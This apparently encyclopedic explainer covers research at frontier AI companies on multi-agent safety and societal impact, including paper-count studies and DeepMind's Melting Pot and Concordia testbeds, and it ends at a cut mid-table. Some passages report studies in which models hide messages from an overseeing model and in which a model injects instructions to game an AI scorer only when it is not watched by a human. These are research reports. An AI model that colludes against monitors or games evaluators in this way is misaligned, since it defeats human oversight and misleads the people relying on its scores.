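# Research on multi-agent interaction and societal effects inside frontier AI companies

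## What is this research, and which company teams do it?

Frontier AI companies, chiefly Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety tests typically check one model for one behavior, such as lying. Testers put the model in a situation where it has the true answer and some reason to give a false one, run the situation many times and count the lies. Such a test doesn't show what happens when many copies of the model act at once. If a thousand people each gave some savings to a copy and told it to trade shares, every copy might be honest with its owner, but the copies might still all sell in the same minute or settle into a pattern that profits them at everyone else's expense.

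A smaller part of the companies' research addresses questions like the one about the market. Some of it is about groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in an environment (a game, a computer, a market) to achieve a goal. Other work is about the people who use AI and how it affects their work, their opinions and public life.

Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise when AI agents interact and that may not appear when researchers test each agent alone. Sociotechnical evaluation means testing an AI system together with the people who use it and the institutions it enters. To evaluate a medical chatbot, for example, researchers would watch patients and clinic staff use it instead of giving it a list of exam questions, as they would in an ordinary test. Societal-impact research is the study of how AI already in use affects people, groups, the economy and public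 institutions. Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team studies how AI affects people "both individually and collectively".

These fields overlap. Anthropic's economics team used a multi-agent experiment, Project Swap, to study an economic question. The team built a miniature market and filled it with copies of Claude, the company's model, to see what works and what breaks when agents trade on people's behalf. In a study of both users and safety, Anthropic's researchers also analysed millions of interactions between people and agents to learn how much autonomy people grant and whether the agents' actions are risky.

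The separate names probably come partly from separate communities. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* describes two camps in thinking about AI risk when the political philosopher Iason Gabriel joined the company in 2017, one working under the name "AI safety" and the other on AI ethics. Research on markets full of agents does not fit neatly into either camp.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

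Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems. The paper classifies the ways groups of agents go wrong, leaving out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system. When we want agents to cooperate and they don't, the failure is miscoordination if they have the same goals and conflict if their goals only partly agree. Collusion is when agents cooperate and we don't want them to.

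Their example of miscoordination comes from driving. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often this would happen on real roads. But each model was following a rule that works among drivers who share it, so testing either one alone against the rules it had learned would not have revealed a problem.

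Conflict arises in mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting where at least one party could have done better without another doing worse. Their definition covers war as well as the overfishing of a lake. In another of their examples, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance to others, but if everybody has one, nobody can get a table, even though each assistant has done what its user wanted. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

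Hammond and colleagues cite some experimental evidence on dilemmas of this sort. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The benchmark's designers tested 15 models in 2024. Even with the most advanced, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. From 2017, petrol stations in Germany widely adopted software that adjusted prices based on past sales, competitors and the weather. Economists later found that adoption had raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets where a station had any competitor. Such programs can collude without being told to, because a program that learns from results may learn that high prices are profitable when a rival's program has learned the same. The evidence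 is indirect, since the economists measured margins and did not observe an agreement between the programs, but unlike most findings in this field, it comes from real customers and prices.

Collusion also matters when testing single models, because many plans for keeping a powerful AI system safe use a second system to monitor it. Those plans fail if the two systems cooperate. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, the experimenters asked one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would miss it. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it.

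Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will mostly shrink as models improve, since agents that communicate well and reason about each other can agree on things like which side of the road to use. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals work against the outcome we want, so a more capable agent may do more damage. So it is not enough to align each agent, in the sense of making it act on the wishes of the person it works for, because agents whose owners disagree will act on those disagreements in the market.

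The authors add seven conditions that can bring on any of these failures. They include private information, security, and feedback between systems that keep adapting to each other, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. To study security, they trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models by inserting instructions into text. They then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When the model had been told that another AI would score the reviews, it tried the trick in 4% of cases, and got a score of 1,000 from a scorer instructed to stay between 0 and 10. When it had been told that a human would score them, it never tried. The 4% rate means little, because the researchers had more or less given the model the method, but a safety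 test with a human judge would have missed the behavior entirely.

Seven of the 44 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo were major contributors, and Michael Dennis, Iason Gabriel, Sébastien Krier, Kate Larson and Georgios Piliouras were advisers. Akbir Khan, one of the organisers, is listed under Anthropic but made most of his contribution while at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Jakob Foerster, another major contributor, had posts at Oxford and Meta AI. No author came from OpenAI. The rest were mostly from universities and non-profit groups. The authors warn that being listed as an author does not commit a person's employer to anything.

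### Three meanings of "neglected"

Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and people say much the same of neighbouring fields. Hammond and colleagues offer two explanations: in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses, and single agents already posed many unsolved problems. The first explanation is quickly becoming outdated. By September 2026, Google DeepMind had set 100 agents to work together on mathematical conjectures, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026).

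Another explanation, which may hold for longer, is incentives. A company that tests how its agents behave among other companies' agents pays for the whole test, while everyone in the market benefits. It also needs help from its rivals, which have trade secrets to protect. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect private companies to do too little if left to themselves.

"Neglected" can mean that there are few papers on a subject, that few people work on it, or that the findings have little effect on what companies decide. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

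Hammond and colleagues write that the vast majority of AI safety research has looked at a single system. Their claim covers the whole field, including universities, and they support it with examples rather than a count of papers. They wrote for a foundation whose purpose is to get more multi-agent research done, which is a reason to want a count, though not a reason to disbelieve them.

Paper counts are a poor measure of staffing. A few prolific researchers with university collaborators can produce many papers, but that output would drop if two of them left. Whether a company neglects a subject in this sense depends on how many people it pays to work on it, and for how long.

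Influence on decisions is the hardest of the three to see from outside, and arguably matters most. The evidence would be a particular finding followed by a particular act, such as a delayed release or a changed product. Anthropic states that its Societal Impacts findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. That is the right kind of claim, but it is the company's own account, and a sceptic would ask which finding led to which change. Google promises less for the essays of the DeepMind Institute, a publishing platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started. The site carries a disclaimer that the essays are conversation starters and not Google's official view, which shows that a company can publish a good deal about society without committing itself to any of it.

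### Who works on what

Most of this work at Anthropic sits in the Anthropic Institute, led by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic says the Institute combines three research teams. Societal Impacts studies how people use Claude by analysing usage at scale and interviewing users, and has asked nearly 81,000 of them what they want from AI and what they fear. Economic Research studies the effects on jobs and the wider economy, and publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which regularly measures how people use AI tools across countries and industries. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what the models can do, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Much of the red team's work is closer to testing single models. The Institute is also starting projects on forecasting AI progress and on AI and the law. Matt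 Botvinick, formerly a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, leads the legal work.

Anthropic's list of research teams also includes Alignment, Interpretability, Science and Engineering, but no team for multi-agent safety. Experiments such as Project Swap come from teams that mainly work on other things, so a reader who looks only at team names will miss them.

Google DeepMind is nearly the reverse case, with a strong line of work on interacting agents. Leibo and Hughes have both worked on it for years, and the experiment with 100 agents is a recent product. The company also includes the subject in its general thinking about safety. In April 2025 Google (2025) announced *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. One of the paper's categories of danger, "structural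 risks", is close to a definition of the multi-agent problem. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) explains it as harm from the interaction of agents, with no single system at fault.

A different part of Google DeepMind studies people and institutions. Google Workspace introduces Gabriel as a staff research scientist in the company's ethics team. The DeepMind Institute provides a public outlet. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes it as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and outside. One of its first essays, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, weighs eleven policies for coping with economic disruption from AI. In another, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. If they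 are right, it will be hard to treat the study of interacting agents as a side branch of safety research. Their essay discusses where AI may be heading and does not report findings about how present agents behave.

OpenAI's recent work in this area has been mostly about how people use ChatGPT and what AI can do in paid jobs, and much less about how agents interact. Researchers also move between the companies. Zoë Hitzig, for example, studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI before joining the Anthropic Institute, where her job is to connect the economic research to model training. Microsoft and Meta also employ people who study agents and the social effects of technology, but the multi-agent report had no author from Microsoft and only one, Foerster, from Meta.

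## What share of the companies' published safety research is it?

Of the reasons people give for calling this research neglected, the easiest to check is that there are few papers. Several researchers have counted them, and their estimates range from zero to more than a quarter of the companies' published safety research, mostly because they counted different things. The share for multi-agent safety is very small in every count, although some of the searches missed relevant work at Google DeepMind. Research on society and the economy, however, is now a large part of what at least one company, Anthropic, publishes.

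### The 2024 baseline

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into eleven categories. They placed none in multi-agent safety. The only other empty category was control, which covers ways to use a model safely even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes. Human feedback, meaning better ways to train models on people's judgments of their answers, accounted for 39% of the papers. Another 24% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers. Robustness accounted for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. These figures are more than two years old, so they are a baseline and don't describe the companies today.

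Delaney and colleagues counted papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. Each paper also had to be about "safe AI development", which they defined as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. They searched the companies' websites, and searched the preprint server arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. They then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to the one category that fitted it best.

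That definition leaves out most societal-impact research. For example, a study of how chatbots affect wages is not about misuse or accidents. Delaney and colleagues also treated the risks of systems already in use as a separate topic. They had no category for effects on society, so their count of zero applies only to multi-agent safety.

Delaney and colleagues write that their figure understates how much the companies do, and they attached a footnote to it. They knew that DeepMind had published papers on interacting agents in general, and cite Melting Pot, its set of test games for cooperation, as an example. Such papers were missing from the count because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website did not link to the paper, or the title, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms. DeepMind also had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent", though the team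 did not describe its work as safety research.

The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* also missed relevant papers because a fault in the code had dropped them from the preprint search. It included only 61 papers and had three empty categories. The study's page on the website of its publisher, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), still describes that version. The corrected version of September 2024 added 19 papers, almost a quarter of the final set. One of the empty categories gained papers, but multi-agent safety remained empty.

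More papers are probably still missing. On LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, one reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that the dataset for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lacked about half of that work. The reply was that neither search had found most of the missing papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. If the dataset can miss half the papers on a popular topic, a count of zero for a small topic is weak evidence that nobody worked on it.

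### Why companies might leave the gap open

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered its reputation, the regulation it faces and the usefulness of its products.

People know whom to blame when a single company's model does harm, but it may be impossible to say who is to blame when harm comes out of an exchange between five companies' agents, so preventing such harm does little for a company's reputation. The same difficulty makes it hard for lawmakers to write a rule for these cases, which leaves companies with less regulation to prepare for. Research on how different companies' agents behave together may also require rivals to cooperate, which could raise antitrust concerns as well as the worry about trade secrets that Hammond and colleagues describe. Companies can still lawfully cooperate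 on things like technical standards, and several already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which was set up to help them cooperate on safety.

Companies do have a commercial reason to study multi-agent interaction, because customers will want agents that deal well with other agents. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant to companies for this reason, but they still named it as one of three areas where they did not expect incentives to shift strongly. They thought progress in these areas might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. Their analysis left out the personal values of staff and leaders, which may matter here because Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind both sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

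The forecast has partly held up. Companies now sell agents, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have run experiments with large groups of them. But in Anthropic's Project Swap, every trader was a copy of Claude. The argument about blame is strongest for harm that arises between different companies' agents, and the incentives there look much as they did in 2024.

### Research on AI in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included the research on deployed systems that the earlier study excluded. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the usual three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The team searched all 9,439 papers for terms related to eight high-risk topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright.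 About 4% of the company papers and about 6% of the university papers matched. The team also counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural effects such as persuasion.

The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, whereas Delaney and colleagues calculated shares of safety papers only, so the figures are not directly comparable. Many of the matching papers were not safety research. Only 18% of the papers on finance and 26% of those on medicine also counted as safety and reliability work.

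The gap between 6 and 16 also overstates the difference, because the universities published more than twice as much overall. Behavioural effects made up about 0.4% of each group's output. The companies do lag on misinformation, with 8 papers against 53, and on medicine, with 9 against 53. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction risks, and want outsiders to have access to usage data. Their own numbers fit the commercial explanation poorly, because university researchers with no product to sell did proportionally only slightly more of this work. But the universities may have done so little partly because they lacked usage data.

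The counts of 6 and 16 are sums of fractions. Under fractional authorship, if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Strauss and colleagues used this method because many computer science papers have dozens of authors at several institutions, and it shrank their sample by about two-fifths. The method is weak in giving every author equal weight, so someone who supplied the central data gets the same credit as someone who commented on a draft.

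The counting method can greatly change a company's total. For example, the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues had 44 authors, seven of them at Google DeepMind. Fractional authorship would credit the company with about 0.16 of a paper. Delaney and colleagues' rule would give the company no credit unless it had put the report on its website, because the first author worked elsewhere. Counting every paper with at least one Google DeepMind author would credit the company with a full paper.

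The keyword search by Strauss and colleagues could miss research of the kind they want more of, and it could count papers that involve no users. Its terms for behavioural effects were variants of "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear), "persuasion", "addictive" and "reward hacking" (earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, often with no user involved). A paper on loneliness among chatbot users would count only if its title or abstract contained a listed word. Apart from "hiring" and "recruiting", none of the eight lists has a word for jobs or wages. The lists also contain no word from the title of *Privacy-preserving insights into real-world AI use*, Anthropic's paper on Clio, its tool for analysing conversations.

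Strauss and colleagues also sorted the safety papers into eight categories, one of which covered both single agents and groups of agents. They describe research in that category as "notably absent" at the companies. However, they included papers from the main database only if the title or abstract contained a term like "language model" or "transformer", which probably excluded most of DeepMind's experiments with agents in games. They also took some Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset, so the two studies are not fully independent.

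A newer keyword search, by Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) in *Brainrot*, found even less about some effects on users. They looked for addiction and for deskilling, which means losing an ability by leaving it to AI. At the leading AI conferences in 2025, they found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000. Across all the conferences and years they examined, two papers dealt with addiction and none with deskilling. They also searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found these subjects "distinctly underplayed" there too.

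Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several reasons, though they admit that their list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies attend first to harms that the law already covers. A harm that is visible in a single answer, such as a slur, is also easier to study than dependence that builds up over many conversations. Academics tend to follow the companies' lead in choosing what to study. But Chalkidis and Søgaard's search of company documents probably understates what the companies know, because the documents released with a new model mostly describe tests of that model, and a company may publish a study of long-term use elsewhere.

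### Counts of the whole field

More recent counts cover conference papers from both inside and outside the companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. It covered every paper accepted since 2019 at the three big machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety research and put 45 of them (about 2%) under multi-agent safety, compared with 657 under interpretability.

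The post also counts safety papers by company. Google DeepMind led 42 and had at least one author on 107, so the count again depends heavily on the rule used for assigning papers. OpenAI had at least one author on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The post does not break these totals down by subject, so the 2% cannot be used as the companies' own share.

Silva and Oduro (2026) did a similar count in *Whose Safety?*, also using a language model to read the papers. They covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found a smaller share on multi-agent safety, 19 of 2,182 papers (0.9%). Some of the difference may come from their leaving out 2026, which accounted for 999 of the safety papers in the other count. Because so few papers qualified, a slightly different definition of multi-agent safety could also double the result.

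Silva and Oduro also found that only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on deployed systems and 1.1% involved studies of people. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence. These shares are low partly because Silva and Oduro put research on discrimination, privacy and misinformation into a separate class, AI ethics, which had 4,226 papers. Counting that work as safety research would give a much higher share.

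Conference counts also leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. For example, Silva and Oduro found two papers on control in six years of conference papers, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual list that includes preprints and forum posts, has 22 items on control from a single year. It also has 24 items on theory and tools for aligning multiple AI systems, about 3% of its roughly 800 links. The list is only a rough guide, because the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and a reader found three invented titles in one section. Still, it suggests that multi-agent safety is a small subject outside the conferences as well.

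### Counting posts at the companies

Another count on LessWrong covered the companies' own publications. A language model labelled 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers as safety, capabilities or other, based only on their titles. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, although the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. There was no separate label for multi-agent or societal work. Such work may have contributed to Anthropic's fall, since any economics posts labelled "other" would have lowered its safety share.

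Readers also objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. They added that all three companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, so their publications are a poor guide to how they divide their effort.

Anthropic saves others some of the sorting. In November 2026 Anthropic listed 221 posts on its research page, divided by team:

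| Team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 51 |
| Frontier Red Team | 38 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Engineering | 28 |
| Economics | 26 |
| Societal Impacts | 25 |
| Science | 18 |

Economics and Societal Impacts together have 51 posts, as many as Alignment and 23% of the total. Engineering covers the systems that keep Claude running, and Science covers the use of AI in scientific research, so it is reasonable to leave both out of a count of safety research. Without them, the share is 51 of 175 posts, or 29%.

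These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Anthropic's alignment researchers have a separate blog, and readers of the title-based count noticed that many of its posts never appeared on the main research page. If there were 50 such posts, the 29% would drop to 23%. Each post also counts once, although posts differ greatly in size. One reports what nearly 81,000 users said about AI, and another describes a pilot scheme for sharing data with outside researchers.

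The 29% figure is compatible with Delaney and colleagues' zero. They looked for papers on multi-agent safety from three companies, up to July 2024. The 51 Anthropic posts run to November 2026 and are about society and the economy, which the earlier study had no category for. Even if Anthropic had published all 51 before July 2024, the count for multi-agent safety could still have been zero.

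## How do Google DeepMind's testbeds measure cooperation between agents?

Google DeepMind has built two testbeds for studying how agents cooperate. Melting Pot is a collection of simple video games in which researchers train agents and then have them play with agents they haven't trained with. Concordia is a similar testbed for language models, which talk and act in a written story. Both are based on the sequential social dilemma, which DeepMind researchers described in 2017.

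### A dilemma made of small moves

The simplest social dilemma is a table of payoffs for two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses R for the payoff each player gets if both cooperate and P for the payoff each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, for sucker. The table is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if the players also have a reason to defect. The reason may be greed (T > R), meaning that a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. It may also be fear (P > S), meaning that a player does better by defecting if the other player defects. Both reasons are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

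Overfishing a lake, though, takes many choices. People go out every day for years, and they can see what the other boats are doing. Leibo and colleagues therefore studied games that last 1,000 steps. A single move, such as turning left or walking forward, is neither cooperative nor selfish, but an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing moves based on what it sees, can be either. To check whether a game is a dilemma, the researchers play some policies they consider cooperative and some they consider selfish against each other, and put the total payoffs in the table. If the payoffs meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Since cooperation is usually a matter of degree, the researchers have to decide where to draw the line between cooperative and selfish policies.

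In Commons Harvest, one of the Melting Pot games, an eaten apple's chance of growing back in each step depends on how many apples are left nearby. It is 2.5% with three apples left, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one, and zero with none. Suppose two agents share a patch with room for four apples, each worth one point. If both eat only when all four apples are there, an apple grows back about every 40 steps, so they share about 25 apples over 1,000 steps. If both grab every apple they see, they get two each and no more grow. If only one grabs, it can take all four while the other waits.

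| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A grabs** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

So R is 12, P is 2, T is 4 and S is 0. This is a social dilemma, but the only reason to grab is fear that the other agent will. An agent that trusts its partner does much better by holding back. With more agents, greed becomes a reason too, because they have to divide the same 25 apples. At about seven agents, the share each gets by holding back falls below the four apples a single grabber could get, and at sixteen it falls below two.

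Leibo and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and gradually does more of whatever earns reward, instead of telling them what to do. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in versions where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer. Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack both reduce to the Prisoner's Dilemma when the researchers summarize them in a table of payoffs. Yet one change made cooperation more likely in one game and less likely in the other, which nobody could have predicted from the table.

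Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained a larger group of agents in a field of apples that regrow much as in the example. The agents first wandered at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the field, and their harvest fell to less than half its initial level at its lowest point. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually passed its initial level.

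However, the agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to show restraint. Their beam removed its target for 25 steps, which left fewer agents to pick apples. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the field much less sustainably. Because the total harvest alone could make the agents look cooperative, Perolat and colleagues also measured how equally the agents shared the apples, how late in the episode they were still collecting them, and how many agents were still in play.

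### Melting Pot

Agents that learn together can become so used to each other that they can't play with anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, compare this to a problem faced by a company making self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars, so they have to drive well in both cases.

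A Melting Pot test starts with a game world, called a substrate, which includes the map, the objects and the rules. In the open version of Commons Harvest, sixteen players move around a field of apple patches, and each sees only a small area around itself. The agents under test, called the focal population, can practise in the substrate as much as their developers like, but they must discover the rules themselves. In DeepMind's own experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps.

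The researchers then add the strangers, called the background population, which they trained separately and which the focal agents have never met. A scenario is a game world with a particular set of strangers. In one Commons Harvest scenario, fourteen focal agents share the field with two strangers that overharvest and shoot often. To do well, the fourteen have to leave enough apples for more to grow and keep the two strangers away from the patches. In a harder version, ten focal agents face six such strangers.

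Resident mode, in which the focal agents are the majority, tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode the focal agents are the minority, so they usually have to work out the existing group's conventions and follow them. The 2021 version also had a test in which every player was a copy of the same agent. This test identifies agents that do well only because others do the work.

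Using trained agents as strangers saves a lot of labor because the researchers can make a new test without designing a new game. They reward an agent for a particular behavior until it does it reliably, or write simple code that switches between several learned behaviors. They could even test for trust, which they did not know how to train. They wanted partners that would each guard one entrance to a room full of apples and leave the other to a teammate, so they penalised agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The agents learned to stay on their own side, which made them look like trustworthy partners.

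The score is based on the focal agents' average reward over an episode, excluding the strangers' rewards. To make games comparable, the researchers rescale this average so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on that exact scenario, with the same strangers. If the random agents collect 10 apples each, the exploiters 30 and the agents under test 20, the score is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5.

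In Clean Up, another of the games, seven players collect apples in an orchard, but the apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and someone has to leave the orchard to clean it. In one scenario, three focal agents meet four strangers that take turns, eating for 250 steps and then cleaning for 250. The right response is to clean while the strangers eat. But agents that have learned to cooperate only until someone lets them down will see four players eating, treat them as freeloaders, and never clean again. This problem might never have appeared if the agents had been tested only with each other.

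### Which training methods did well?

In 2021 Leibo and colleagues tested three methods on 21 games and about 85 scenarios. V-MPO, a fairly new general-purpose method, had the best average score. OPRE, designed for games with several agents, came second, and A3C, an older general-purpose method, came third. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 50 games and more than 250 scenarios and tested the methods again. A modified A3C came first and OPRE last. They think the ranking changed mainly because of a component that adjusts for the size of the rewards in different games, which only V-MPO had in 2021 but all three methods had in 2022. They warn readers not to judge the methods by these results, because they had not carefully tuned them.

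In "prosocial" training, each agent receives the group's average reward instead of its own. Overall, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones in both years. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is rewarded only if the partner cooperates too, some prosocial agents did as well as selfish ones in training but scored closer to random with unfamiliar partners. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to balance self-interest and concern for others depending on the situation.

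Every method performed poorly in some games. In 2021, no agent beat random play in Collaborative Cooking, in which players prepare recipes together, even in training. In 2022, agents playing with strangers still scored close to random in Collaborative Cooking, a rock-paper-scissors game and a version of capture the flag. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent strangers.

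Agapiou and colleagues also describe faults in the scale. In 16 scenarios, the exploiter meant to mark the top of the scale did no better than random. They fixed five of these by training a different exploiter, but scores in the others look too high. In a game called Coins, the random agent does so badly that every method scores high by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. So a high score in Melting Pot doesn't always mean that the agents cooperated, and it helps to watch them play.

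A public contest tested the scoring harder. Twenty-three teams entered agents, and the organisers ran them on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results. The average across 26 submissions was about 1.2, on a scale where 1 is the best of DeepMind's own results from *Melting Pot 2.0*. But the winning team had written rules by hand for particular games, which shows little of the general ability to cooperate that the contest was meant to find.

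Tešić and colleagues studied what the scores reflected. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social skills they thought it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues estimated the probability that each submission had each skill, along with its "base chance" of doing well when a skill was not needed. They modelled the expected score in a scenario as the product of these numbers, using the skill's probability where the scenario requires the skill and the base chance where it doesn't. Higher-scoring submissions had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. So some of the leaders probably ranked highly because they did well where cooperation didn't matter.

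The estimates are rough. Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the sixteen tags, because some were duplicates and others were not associated with lower scores. Few scenarios required some of the remaining skills, and the model predicted the results of several submissions poorly. The explanation still fits the hand-written winner, and suggests that the contest needed more scenarios in which an agent can't do well on its own.

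### Concordia

Melting Pot agents can't talk, so the testbed leaves out most of how people cooperate. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia for simulations whose agents are language models and do nearly everything in words.

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which used Concordia for an economic simulation, describes how the agents work. Each agent has a memory of what it has observed. When it has to act, parts of its program search the memory for relevant information, such as its goals or what it knows about the person in front of it, and a language model summarises the results. The model then uses the summary to write what the agent tries to do. Whoever builds the simulation chooses these parts, so one agent might consider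 social norms and another only money.

A separate program called the game master, which also uses a language model, determines what happens next. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one person describes the world and the others say what their characters attempt. If a fruit seller offers to sell an apple for two coins and the customer accepts, the game master writes down what happened, and the characters observe the result. It can also track quantities such as money as numbers, which makes it harder for an agent to spend coins it doesn't have.

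To build a scenario, a researcher writes the setting, gives the characters memories and goals, and decides what the game master should track. Scoring depends on the scenario. In the contest that Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored in 2024, a language model assigned scores based on the outcomes the game master produced.

### The 2024 contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the contest, which was part of the NeurIPS conference. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google with 9 billion parameters, so that rich teams could not win by using a better model. Teams could write only the code around the model, which controls things such as what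 the agent remembers and what it thinks about before acting.

The contest had five settings. Friends who like different pubs choose which one to go to, and some pubs close without warning. Merchants haggle over fruit. Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike. In a reality show, contestants discuss their plans before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

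As in Melting Pot, the organisers tested agents both as the majority and as a minority among unfamiliar agents. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested those agents on 14 new scenarios with different places, times and characters. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but some included uncooperative characters to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited.

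The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. Averages for individual scenarios varied a lot, with one close to 0.9. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where an agent had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behavior. Only five agents were significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline.

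In the final, the five leading agents and the baseline played with each other. The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, which is also used in chess and is based on who does better than whom.

| Agent | Rank in the first stage (of 26) | Rank in the final (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
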